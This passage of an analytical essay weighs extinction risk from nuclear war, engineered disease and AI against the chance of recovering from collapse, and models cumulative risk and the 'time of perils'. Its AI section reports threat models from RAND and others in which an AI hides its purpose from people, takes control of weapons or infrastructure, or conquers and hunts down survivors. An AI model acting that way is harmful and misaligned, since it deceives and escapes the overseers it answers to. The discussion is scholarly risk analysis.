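Climate modellers disagree about how bad this would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and a war between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expect the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. The disagreement matters greatly for estimates of the death toll but has little bearing on extinction, because even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive.

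The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that helped develop Cold War nuclear strategy, considered a more extreme case in a 2025 study of extinction risk from AI. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team imagined an AI that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and concluded that some people would probably still survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

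Scholars disagree about whether humans would survive an asteroid impact of that size, which makes the comparison less reassuring. The conclusion also applies only to today's arsenals, and governments could rebuild to the 1980s peak of more than 70,000 warheads. Still, two different lines of work support the conclusion that a nuclear war would leave survivors, and the superforecasters' median of 0.074% for extinction by 2100 is consistent with that.

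ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war would matter more through its effect on other dangers. A world recovering from one might be unable to divert an asteroid, for example, or contain a new disease. Of the three layers, the war would weaken prevention and response against later dangers, but would not itself break through resilience.

### Engineered disease

Disease can reach places that no one would have reason to bomb, but the historical record suggests that it rarely wipes out a species by itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The epidemics that followed European colonisation of the Americas are the worst known case among humans, and were far deadlier than the 1918 flu. By one estimate, they killed 90% of the indigenous population, but the rest survived despite conquest.

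To cause extinction, a disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. To get below the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million.

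Engineering might remove some of the limits on natural disease, but expert estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens differ widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Snyder-Beattie and Millett, who call the probability of extinction from an engineered agent extremely low but do not rule it out. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 0.01%, more than 300 times lower. Ord's figure also includes unrecoverable collapse, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

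Vermeer's team at RAND judged engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, unlike nuclear war. The main obstacle it identified was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an attacker would need to infect them anyway or kill them some other way. But isolation might not protect people from every biological danger. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They warned that such bacteria could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If the bacteria spread through the environment, a community might have to protect its food and soil as well as avoid other people.

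Very few people would want to cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks and tried to develop biological weapons. It is one of the clearest examples of a group with an apocalyptic aim, yet it intended to spare its own several thousand members. Governments that have run biological weapons programmes wanted to win wars, so they had even more reason to leave survivors. An accident or a weapon that got out of control would not depend on anyone wanting extinction, but nobody would be directing it towards the last isolated communities.

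### Artificial intelligence

Luke Muehlhauser argued that AI is a special case because a hostile superintelligence could look for survivors and kill them. If it did, resilience would fail for a reason that does not apply to the other technologies, since soot and microbes cannot seek out people who have found shelter.

The RAND study examines most directly whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team then examined how AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. It asked only whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try.

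Besides disease, the team could not dismiss a second route to extinction, the deliberate production of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. If AI merely accelerated ordinary climate change, people would move to places that were still habitable, even the poles, but Vermeer writes that making enough of these gases could leave no such place. So although the article emphasises how hard it would be to kill everyone, the team did not confirm its starting hypothesis.

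Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after human society had begun to collapse. Vermeer considers all four conditions demanding, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build a system that met them, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people highly value its benefits. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics.

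The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* because the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods that human analysts already know. This is a fair objection to any claim that extinction is impossible. But it applies to any study of the question, since nobody can list the methods of something cleverer than themselves, and it doesn't show how likely an AI would be to succeed.

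The group also objects that RAND asked how an AI could kill 8 billion people who were free to respond, when an AI might take control first. Conquerors usually take control by making resistance seem hopeless, without killing most of the population. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. If an AI gained lasting control in a similar way, it could cause extinction later by any means and over any length of time.

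A reader replied that loss of control would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everybody, and asked for a concrete strategy. Someone defending the article answered that a ruler can order some subjects to kill others, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in secure control would have no deadline. This seems right but incomplete. Remote communities are hard to reach in a sudden disaster, but remoteness protects them less against an opponent that can keep looking for centuries. Whether conquest leads to extinction, though, depends on what the conqueror wants. In the Dutch example, the occupiers murdered most of the country's Jews, but the great majority of the population survived the war.

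Hadshar reports that forecasters in the tournament had raised the same question of motive. Some argued that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing millions of people in remote places, and might look for resources in space instead. Others thought people could die without being targets. An AI might use up resources that humans need, change the environment to suit itself, for instance by lowering temperatures, or fight other AI systems with humans caught in between. These scenarios cast doubt on one of RAND's four conditions, that the AI must have extinction as its objective, because a system could make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal.

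This suggests that if an AI ever gained such control, the resilience that protects humanity in a nuclear war or pandemic would be a much weaker defence, though it doesn't show that an AI will gain it. This fits the forecasts, in which AI catastrophes were far more likely than nuclear ones to end in extinction. AI researchers are divided. In a survey of 2,778 of them that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

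### Whether survivors of a collapse would die out

A disaster that leaves survivors could still lead to extinction if civilisation collapsed and the survivors could not cope without it. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, gives the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of a society's established social and political complexity. By this definition, a society can collapse while most of its members are alive, or lose many of them without collapsing.

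Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, asked whether the survivors would die out within a few decades. She concluded that this was unlikely, partly because disasters affect some regions less than others, so some populations would probably escape the worst. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, report her estimate that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the human population. The tournament's threshold for extinction was 5,000 survivors, so by her estimate humanity could recover from an event that forecasters would have to count as extinction.

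The number of separate groups matters as well as the number of people. Suppose that 800,000 survivors live in 800 communities of 1,000 people, and that each community has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 0.03%. With 80 groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the chance is about 0.02%. In both cases humanity would be very likely to survive, even though each group would probably die out.

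This calculation can mislead, because the same conditions could kill every group. A long winter might ruin harvests everywhere, or a pathogen might persist in the environment. A hostile AI would also be a threat common to all the groups. If there is a 10% chance that conditions are unsurvivable everywhere, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. The argument from scattered survivors is therefore strongest for disasters that vary from place to place and end soon.

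Rodriguez excluded the chance that a second catastrophe would kill the survivors, and the chance that centuries of stagnation would end in extinction. She also did not estimate how likely survivors were to fall into permanent stagnation or an unrecoverable dystopia. Her work is evidence that collapse would rarely cause extinction quickly, but it provides much less evidence about whether civilisation would recover.

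Rebuilding the population would take a long time by human standards, though not compared with the billion years in Parfit's argument. The table shows how long the survivors would take to reach 8 billion at two constant growth rates. Before industrialisation, the world's population generally grew by less than 0.1% a year.

| Survivors | At 1% growth a year | At 0.1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 70 years | 690 years |
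| 80 million | 460 years | 4,600 years |
| 800,000 | 930 years | 9,200 years |
| 300 | 1,700 years | 17,000 years |

Over the longer periods, survivors are more likely to suffer another disaster and less likely to preserve the knowledge that an industrial society needs. Beckstead had doubts about recovery because a large population would not automatically recreate that knowledge or the institutions that produced it.

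### What past disasters show about recovery

Europe's recovery from the Black Death is weak evidence that a modern civilisation would recover from a much worse disaster. Even at the high end of the estimates, the plague killed 45% of humanity, so the population had to grow by only about four-fifths to make up the loss. The disease left buildings, tools and written records intact and did not darken the sky. Most people in the fourteenth century also grew food near where they lived, whereas a modern city depends on electricity, fuel and deliveries from far away.

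Modern survivors would also have some advantages, since they would know what causes disease and which technologies are possible, and could salvage an enormous amount of metal and machinery. These advantages may or may not outweigh their greater dependence on supply chains. Evidence from the Black Death can't resolve this question, because its survivors had neither the advantages nor the dependence.

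The epidemics in the Americas are closer in severity and much less encouraging. Many of the societies that lost nine-tenths of their people never had the chance to rebuild on their own terms, mainly because outsiders whose own societies were intact conquered them. But a global catastrophe might leave no such outsiders, though some countries would probably suffer much less than others and could come to dominate the rest.

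Other historical collapses were regional, so people elsewhere kept the skills that the collapsed society lost. Historians also disagree about why societies collapse. Luke Kemp, in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, links fragility to inequality and to hierarchies in which elites extract wealth from everyone else. If he is right, how a society is governed before a disaster affects how well it withstands one. *No Place to Hide?* also lists democratic government and lower inequality among the features of resilient places. ÓhÉigeartaigh groups the book's next chapter, by Haydn Belfield on collapse and recovery, with work by MacAskill and by Maher and Baum on what could lead from a collapse to either recovery or extinction. None of this research provides a recovery rate that planners could apply to a modern global collapse, because no such collapse has happened.

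Several disasters could also happen together or cause one another. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that some of the worst mass extinctions seem to have involved several stresses that reinforced each other, such as warming and the loss of oxygen from the oceans. A disaster that cut off power and food today would quickly make cities uninhabitable, and the resulting disorder could lead to war. He still thinks total extinction would be very hard to bring about, even through a combination of disasters. Combined shocks seem more likely to turn a recoverable disaster into an unrecoverable collapse than to kill the last few thousand people.

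### Whether many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe might have no recognisable beginning. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an extremely powerful AI causes an abrupt disaster, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

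Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI systems have filled public debate with convincing fakes, networked household devices have become easy to attack, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, people no longer trust official information enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system could have caused this outcome. The blackout does so much damage because the earlier harms have removed most of what would have contained it.

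She anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that modern societies are much more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, a local problem that became global within months. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic. Interconnection is also weakest in the isolated places that matter most for the survival of the species. Her scenario makes global collapse more believable than extinction, and whether such a collapse is an existential catastrophe depends on the chance of recovery, which she does not estimate.

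In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If machines could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed.

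Competition would drive the change. A company that kept humans making its decisions would lose business to one that let AI make them, and a state that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss of human influence would make the next harder to resist, because companies could use their growing economic power to shape laws and public opinion. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone, and without a sudden jump in AI abilities.

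Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In "relative disempowerment", people might be richer than today, through welfare payments or ownership of capital, but they would no longer decide what the economy is for. In "absolute disempowerment", they could not meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep humans alive. In the past, a society that failed to feed its people eventually stopped working, because it depended on them. A fully automated economy might keep running without them, and the result could be extinction.

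*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part of this account into a flowchart, from widespread use of AI to the loss of viable jobs and then to people who cannot afford to survive. The paper concludes that much of the work to manage the risk would come late in the process, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The pathway also looks easiest to interrupt at that stage, because citizens who could still vote, strike or rebel would have strong reasons to demand food and income long before they died out.

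Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader version of this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, and that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they think is coming, as when a rumour about a bank causes a run on it. He therefore expects conflict over AI before the technology reaches the level these scenarios assume.

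The criticism is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They assume that resistance usually fails because those who resist lose out to those who don't. Jedlička is right that this is an assumption and that history contains many exceptions. But opposition does not necessarily make the future safer, because instead of stopping disempowerment it might lead to a war between states or factions that is itself a global catastrophe.

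These accounts make it harder to separate planning for extinction from planning for lesser harms. Kasirzadeh says that the usual division between AI's social and existential risks is unsound, because social harms may be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. She wants central controls on the most advanced AI, to guard against a decisive event, and many regulators to watch how smaller harms combine. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that a sudden takeover is possible, and they add a gradual route that could lead to permanent loss of control or to extinction. Someone who takes extinction seriously can therefore still have a strong reason to work on surveillance, unemployment and failing institutions. The strength of that reason depends on how likely those problems are to grow into something irreversible, which neither work estimates.

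### How likely non-recovery would have to be

For disasters with a clear death toll, it is possible to work out how likely non-recovery must be before lesser catastrophes threaten the long-term future more than extinction does. Let C be the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and X the probability of extinction. If every extinction would also count as a catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction is C − X. Let n be the chance that survivors of such a catastrophe never regain a civilisation with comparable prospects. Lesser catastrophes then lead to non-recovery with probability (C − X) × n, and this equals the probability of extinction when

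n = X / (C − X).

If n is above this break-even value, lesser catastrophes account for more of the long-term risk, provided that non-recovery would be as bad as extinction. The table uses the medians for 2100 from the 2022 tournament.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe short of extinction | Break-even chance of non-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 8.05% | 12% |
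| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 3.93% | 2% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1.75% | 22% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 9% | 33% |

The superforecasters' figures for disease give a break-even value of about 0.7%. Someone who accepts these forecasts and thinks even 5% of nuclear or pandemic catastrophes would end in permanent collapse should worry more about failed recovery than about extinction from those causes. For AI, the same 5% would leave extinction as the larger concern. Beckstead's dual focus looks well suited to nuclear war and disease, but a focus on extinction is easier to defend for AI.

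It is much less clear whether the true chance of non-recovery after a nuclear catastrophe is above 2%. Ord's estimates of 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war imply that about one such war in fifty would destroy humanity's potential by any route, including extinction, so on his figures the chance of non-recovery is no higher than the superforecasters' break-even value. Beckstead thought full recovery was significantly more likely than not, which is consistent with a chance of non-recovery of either 1% or 30%.

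The break-even value also applies to the average catastrophe, which may be unlike the worst ones. Suppose that 80% of nuclear catastrophes are relatively small and have a 0.5% chance of non-recovery, while the other 20% kill most of humanity and have a 10% chance. The average chance is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%, just above the break-even value. The worst fifth of catastrophes contributes more than four-fifths of that average. A planner might then reasonably focus on preventing very large nuclear wars and helping survivors rebuild, without treating every disaster that kills 10% of humanity as a threat to the distant future.

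The break-even values also depend on how bad non-recovery would be. If a permanently collapsed civilisation kept half of the value that humanity could otherwise have achieved, every break-even value would double, to about 25% for any cause and about 67% for AI on the experts' figures. Someone who thinks that simple farming societies could live well for a million years will therefore arrive at a higher break-even value than someone who regards them as a total loss.

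The table also subtracts one group median from another, which can produce a figure that matches no forecaster's view. If three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 15% respectively, the medians are 10% and 1%, and the formula gives a break-even value of 11%. But the forecasters' own values are 100%, 1% and 300%. A value above 100% means that extinction is the larger risk even if no survivors ever recover. The superforecasters' answers for AI varied so widely that something similar could have happened there. Calculating the value for each forecaster and then taking the median would be better.

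Finally, the calculation leaves out most of the gradual routes. The tournament counted a catastrophe only if 10% of humanity died within five years, and a slow decline might never reach that rate even if it ended in extinction. Such an extinction would add to X but not to C, so the subtraction would be wrong. Relative disempowerment would appear in neither figure, since people might permanently lose control of their future while remaining alive and prosperous. A forecaster who thinks these outcomes are likely would need to estimate them separately, probably over a period much longer than five years.

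## Why one century or several changes the size and urgency of the risk

### How risk accumulates

A longer period makes extinction more probable even if the danger never grows. Suppose the hazard rate is r per century. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, and to survive n centuries it has to do this n times in a row, with probability (1 − r)^n. The probability of extinction within n centuries is therefore

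1 − (1 − r)^n.

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If r has that value, the formula gives a risk of 17% over one century, 42% over three, 60% over five and 97% over twenty.

The real rate may vary from century to century, because people invent weapons and defences at different times and the ability to use them spreads. The total risk over several centuries is then 1 minus the product of the chances of surviving each one. The three cases below all start with a rate of one in six.

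| Rate in later centuries | Extinction within one century | Within three | Within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each century | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Stays the same | 17% | 42% | 60% |
| Rises by half each century | 17% | 61% | 97% |

If the rate of extinction risk keeps halving, the total risk never gets much above 30%, however long humanity lasts. If the rate stays constant or rises, extinction is eventually certain. An estimate that stops at 2100 can't distinguish these futures. Much of the risk it includes may also come from technologies that nobody has built yet, so it doesn't measure the danger today.

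*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, a 2017 paper, gives an example of an annual risk that rises over time. The risk in its model depends on how many actors could build a civilisation-ending weapon and how likely each of them is to use it in a given year. If civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years with a fixed number of actors, 1% annual growth in their number reduces that period to about 190 years. On these figures, growth raises the chance of destruction within one century from 11% to 18%, but within three centuries from 29% to 89%.

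### The time of perils

Many people who think the present risk is high expect it to fall later. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) traces the name for such a period, the "time of perils", to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined that on many planets a species might discover science and quickly gain the power to destroy itself. Some species would limit what their members may do and come through safely, while others would perish.

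Parfit wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he wrote that if people acted wisely during those centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. "The next few centuries" leaves open whether the danger will end by 2100 or around 2500. Ord thinks that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that humanity could become much safer as it matures.

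MacAskill explains that the argument depends on the risk falling later. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. If it rises even higher, people living then may have the more important job. He adds that a dangerous period matters for decisions only if people living in it can do something about the danger.

### Why a higher risk can make the future less valuable

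It seems obvious that the higher the risk of extinction, the more it is worth to reduce it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this is wrong if the risk will stay high. He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk in each century is always r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then

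v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is one in six, this comes to 5v, so humanity's expected future is worth only as much as five centuries, even though the model places no limit on how long humanity might last.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The gain takes three steps to work out:

1. The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r.
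2. If humanity survives, it has this century's value, v, and the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r. Together these make v/r.
3. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which is f × v.

The value of reducing the risk, r, by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is, so halving a risk of 20% is worth the same as halving a risk of 2%. When r is higher, the same fractional reduction removes more probability of extinction, but there is also a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

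Removing 1% of this century's risk would still be a large gain, worth a hundredth of a century, or one year of life for the whole human race. Thorstad also considers removing one trillionth of the risk. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth less than one year of one person's life, and he reasonably suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. His result therefore most weakens calculations like Bostrom's, in which a tiny reduction in risk outweighs almost everything else. It does not affect Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on prevention, because they counted mainly the benefits to people alive today.

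A shorter expected future also narrows the gap between extinction and lesser catastrophes. If the future is worth five centuries, a disaster that destroys one century's worth of value is a fifth as bad as extinction. If humanity could expect 10,000 safe centuries, the same disaster would be one ten-thousandth as bad, and Parfit's ranking would be much more secure.

Thorstad tries several ways of making the gain larger:

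- **A fixed number of percentage points.** If somebody reduces the risk by d, where d is a probability and not a fraction of the existing risk, the gain is d × v/r. The gain is smaller when the existing risk is higher, so this makes matters worse for anyone who thinks the risk is high.
- **Lasting protection.** Institutions founded today might reduce the risk in every future century. With r at one in six, a permanent reduction of 10% is worth only two-thirds of v. A permanent reduction of 90% is worth 54v.
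- **A growing civilisation.** Later centuries may be worth more because they contain more people with better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number (the third century being worth three times the first), the gain is 6 × f × v. If it grows with the square of the number, the gain is 66 × f × v.

If the value of each century grows with the cube of its number, the gain rises to nearly 1,100 × f × v. A civilisation might grow that way if it expanded through space in every direction at a steady speed, so Thorstad's argument is weaker against someone who expects such expansion to begin soon. He gives three reasons for doubt. Demographers expect the human population to shrink, a spacefaring civilisation would have to be unusually intent on expansion to keep settling in every direction at once, and the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference. If the risk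 is one in six per century and expansion begins only after ten centuries, humanity has a 16% chance of surviving long enough to see it.

### How much the length of the perils matters

Thorstad thinks that the best way to combine a high present risk with an enormous gain from reducing it is the time of perils. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower rate, q. A world that had reached safety would have an expected value of v(1 − q)/q, or 9,999v if q is 0.01% a century. Call this value S. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then gains

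f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S.

The first part is the extra value during the perils, which is at most f × v. In the second part, f × r is the additional chance of surviving this century. It counts only if humanity also survives the other dangerous centuries, so the formula multiplies it by (1 − r)^(N − 1). The table gives the gain in multiples of f × v, with r at one in six.

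| Length of the perils | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 17 | 167 | 1,670 |
| 3 centuries | 12 | 116 | 1,160 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 33 | 320 |
| 20 centuries | 1.5 | 6 | 50 |
| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If the perils last three centuries instead of one, the gain falls by about 30%, which is tiny compared with the disagreements about the risk itself. If they last twenty centuries instead of three, it falls more than twentyfold (with the later risk at 0.01% a century). Parfit's "few centuries" is therefore precise enough for this purpose, provided it doesn't mean a few dozen. The later level of risk matters at least as much as how long the perils last, since the gain is no more than 17 × f × v if the risk falls only to 1% a century.

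Thorstad illustrates why the length of a dangerous period matters with a person who has a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should spend heavily on staying alive, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, death is almost certain whatever the person does, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time left.

The gain now rises with the present risk only until r reaches 1/N, where the expression r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) is largest. If the perils last three centuries, that point is a risk of about one in three per century. If they last twenty, it is about 5%, and a higher risk makes the effort less valuable because humanity is unlikely to survive the later centuries.

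Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and the optimistic rows dominate an average over the possibilities. Suppose a planner gives a 10% chance to three centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.01%, and a 90% chance to a constant risk. The expected gain is 0.1 × 1,160 + 0.9 × 1, or about 117 × f × v. The gain falls to a few times f × v only if the planner gives the short time of perils a probability well under 1%. This is a serious difficulty for Thorstad, because his objections give reasons to doubt a short time of perils but hardly justify that much confidence against it. The difficulty will matter less to anyone who distrusts bets on improbable but enormous benefits.

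### Space settlement and growing prudence

A fall in risk from one in six to 0.01% a century is a nearly 1,700-fold reduction, so there must be strong reasons to expect it. Sagan and Parfit hoped that settling other planets would help, because a single disaster would no longer reach everyone. *High risk, low reward* accepts that this would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates that all natural risks over the next century add up to about one in ten thousand, so removing them would hardly change a total of one in six.

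Thorstad doubts that nearby space colonies would give much protection against the dangers that worry Ord most. A few colonists on Mars could probably do little to resist a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth, and people who had engineered a pathogen to kill everybody might also send it to another planet. Colonies around distant stars could be safer, since any attack would take years to arrive, but Thorstad doesn't expect them for many millennia. He also notes that some writers, including Torres, think space settlement would increase the risk, for example by causing wars.

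How much colonies would help depends on whether their dangers are independent. Suppose five self-sufficient planets each have a one in six risk of losing their whole population in a century, and people resettle any planet that dies. If the risks are independent, the probability that all five die in the same century is about one in 7,800, close to the fall in the last column of the table. But if there is even a 1% chance per century of a catastrophe that can reach every planet, the risk never falls below 1%, however many planets people settle. Thorstad seems right that hostile AI and deliberate attacks are dangers of this kind. An accidental pandemic might not be, because the months-long journey between planets would act as a quarantine.

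Ord's main reason for expecting the risk to fall is growing prudence. He compares humanity to an adolescent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people don't change much. Thorstad mainly objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why this should happen quickly or how it would reduce the risk by so much. He notes that some countries have created commissioners and citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but he doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

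Thorstad's argument about unity is less convincing. Several countries contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world under one government would therefore multiply the number of people such a government cares about by at most twenty, and he concludes that the importance of reducing existential risk could not rise by more than that. But a limit on how much more a government would care about the risk does not limit how far the risk would fall. Two rivals who each build a weapon out of fear of the other might both abandon it under an agreement they could verify, without caring any more about humanity. Prudence could therefore produce a larger fall than Thorstad allows, although he is right that nobody has shown that it will.

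### Whether a richer world would be safer

In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) drew on the economics of pollution to argue for the time of perils. A country may become dirtier as it industrialises and then cleaner once its people are rich enough to prefer clean air to more goods. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, and Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk could follow it too.

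Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a fall in risk, but he has three objections. First, consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame technology. Second, safety research can create new dangers, because a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Third, the model assumes that society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety. In practice, each country would like others to pay for protection that benefits everyone, and politicians have an incentive to put winning elections first.

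Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, present a revised model, which they believe withstands the criticism. In it, technology sets the most that people could consume, A. Society allows itself a share x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, through bans on dangerous processes or spending on things such as the detection of pandemics. The hazard rate is

hazard = k × A^α × x^β,

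where k is a constant. Since α is positive, better technology always increases the hazard if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and devoted all further growth to safety would become safer.

A planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety over time. While people are poor, more consumption improves their lives greatly and the future is worth less, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share. Whether this is enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of escaping man-made catastrophe forever; otherwise, such a catastrophe is inevitable. Trammell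 and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5 in their simulation, a value they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

This answers Thorstad's first objection, because technology now raises the hazard directly. The example of asteroid deflection in effect raises doubt about whether β is larger than α, that is, whether people can always buy more safety by giving up enough consumption. The model assumes this and cannot prove it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefits of growth, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. A comment in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggests that such a failure might arise because governments buy dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they are.

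The simulation produces a time of perils much longer than a few centuries. It starts in about 1949 and sets the present hazard at 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century. The hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now. In the long run it falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve and about 1,700 years to fall a thousandfold. More than half of the remaining danger comes after the next hundred years. Yet humanity has a 65% chance of surviving all of it, because the hazard never rises much above its present level. The chance of surviving the whole dangerous period is what matters in the end, and it can be higher over a long period of moderate risk than over a short one of very high risk.

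The 65% is only an illustration, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the pattern clear. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 version, concludes that the paper should not change readers' views much. That judgement seems fair for the later version too, which describes how the risk could fall but gives little evidence that governments are acting that way.

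### Whether to hurry through the dangerous period

Whether a time of perils calls for slower technological progress depends on how technology causes the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish between state risk, which comes from having a technology, and transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. A stockpile of nuclear weapons creates state risk for as long as it exists, while the first test of an unfamiliar technology creates transition risk.

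Faster progress reduces total state risk if it brings a safer world sooner. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation would make catastrophe certain, because humanity would face the same hazard every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if they repeated this often enough, they would eventually fail to avoid catastrophe.

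The answer is less clear for transition risk. If each discovery carries its own fixed risk, ten discoveries carry the same total risk whether people make them over ten years or a hundred. Stopping altogether would be safest only if existing technology were harmless. In a later *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero. Their result concerns progress in general, so it does not count against restricting a particular dangerous technology.

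*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI over a much shorter period. Its main scenario assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Half of the hazard comes from the time developers spend at each level of capability, and half from each increase in capability. If developers took twice as long and learned nothing from the extra time, the first half would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5%. But the model also includes safety research, which reduces every later hazard, so whether delay helps depends on how quickly that research progresses.

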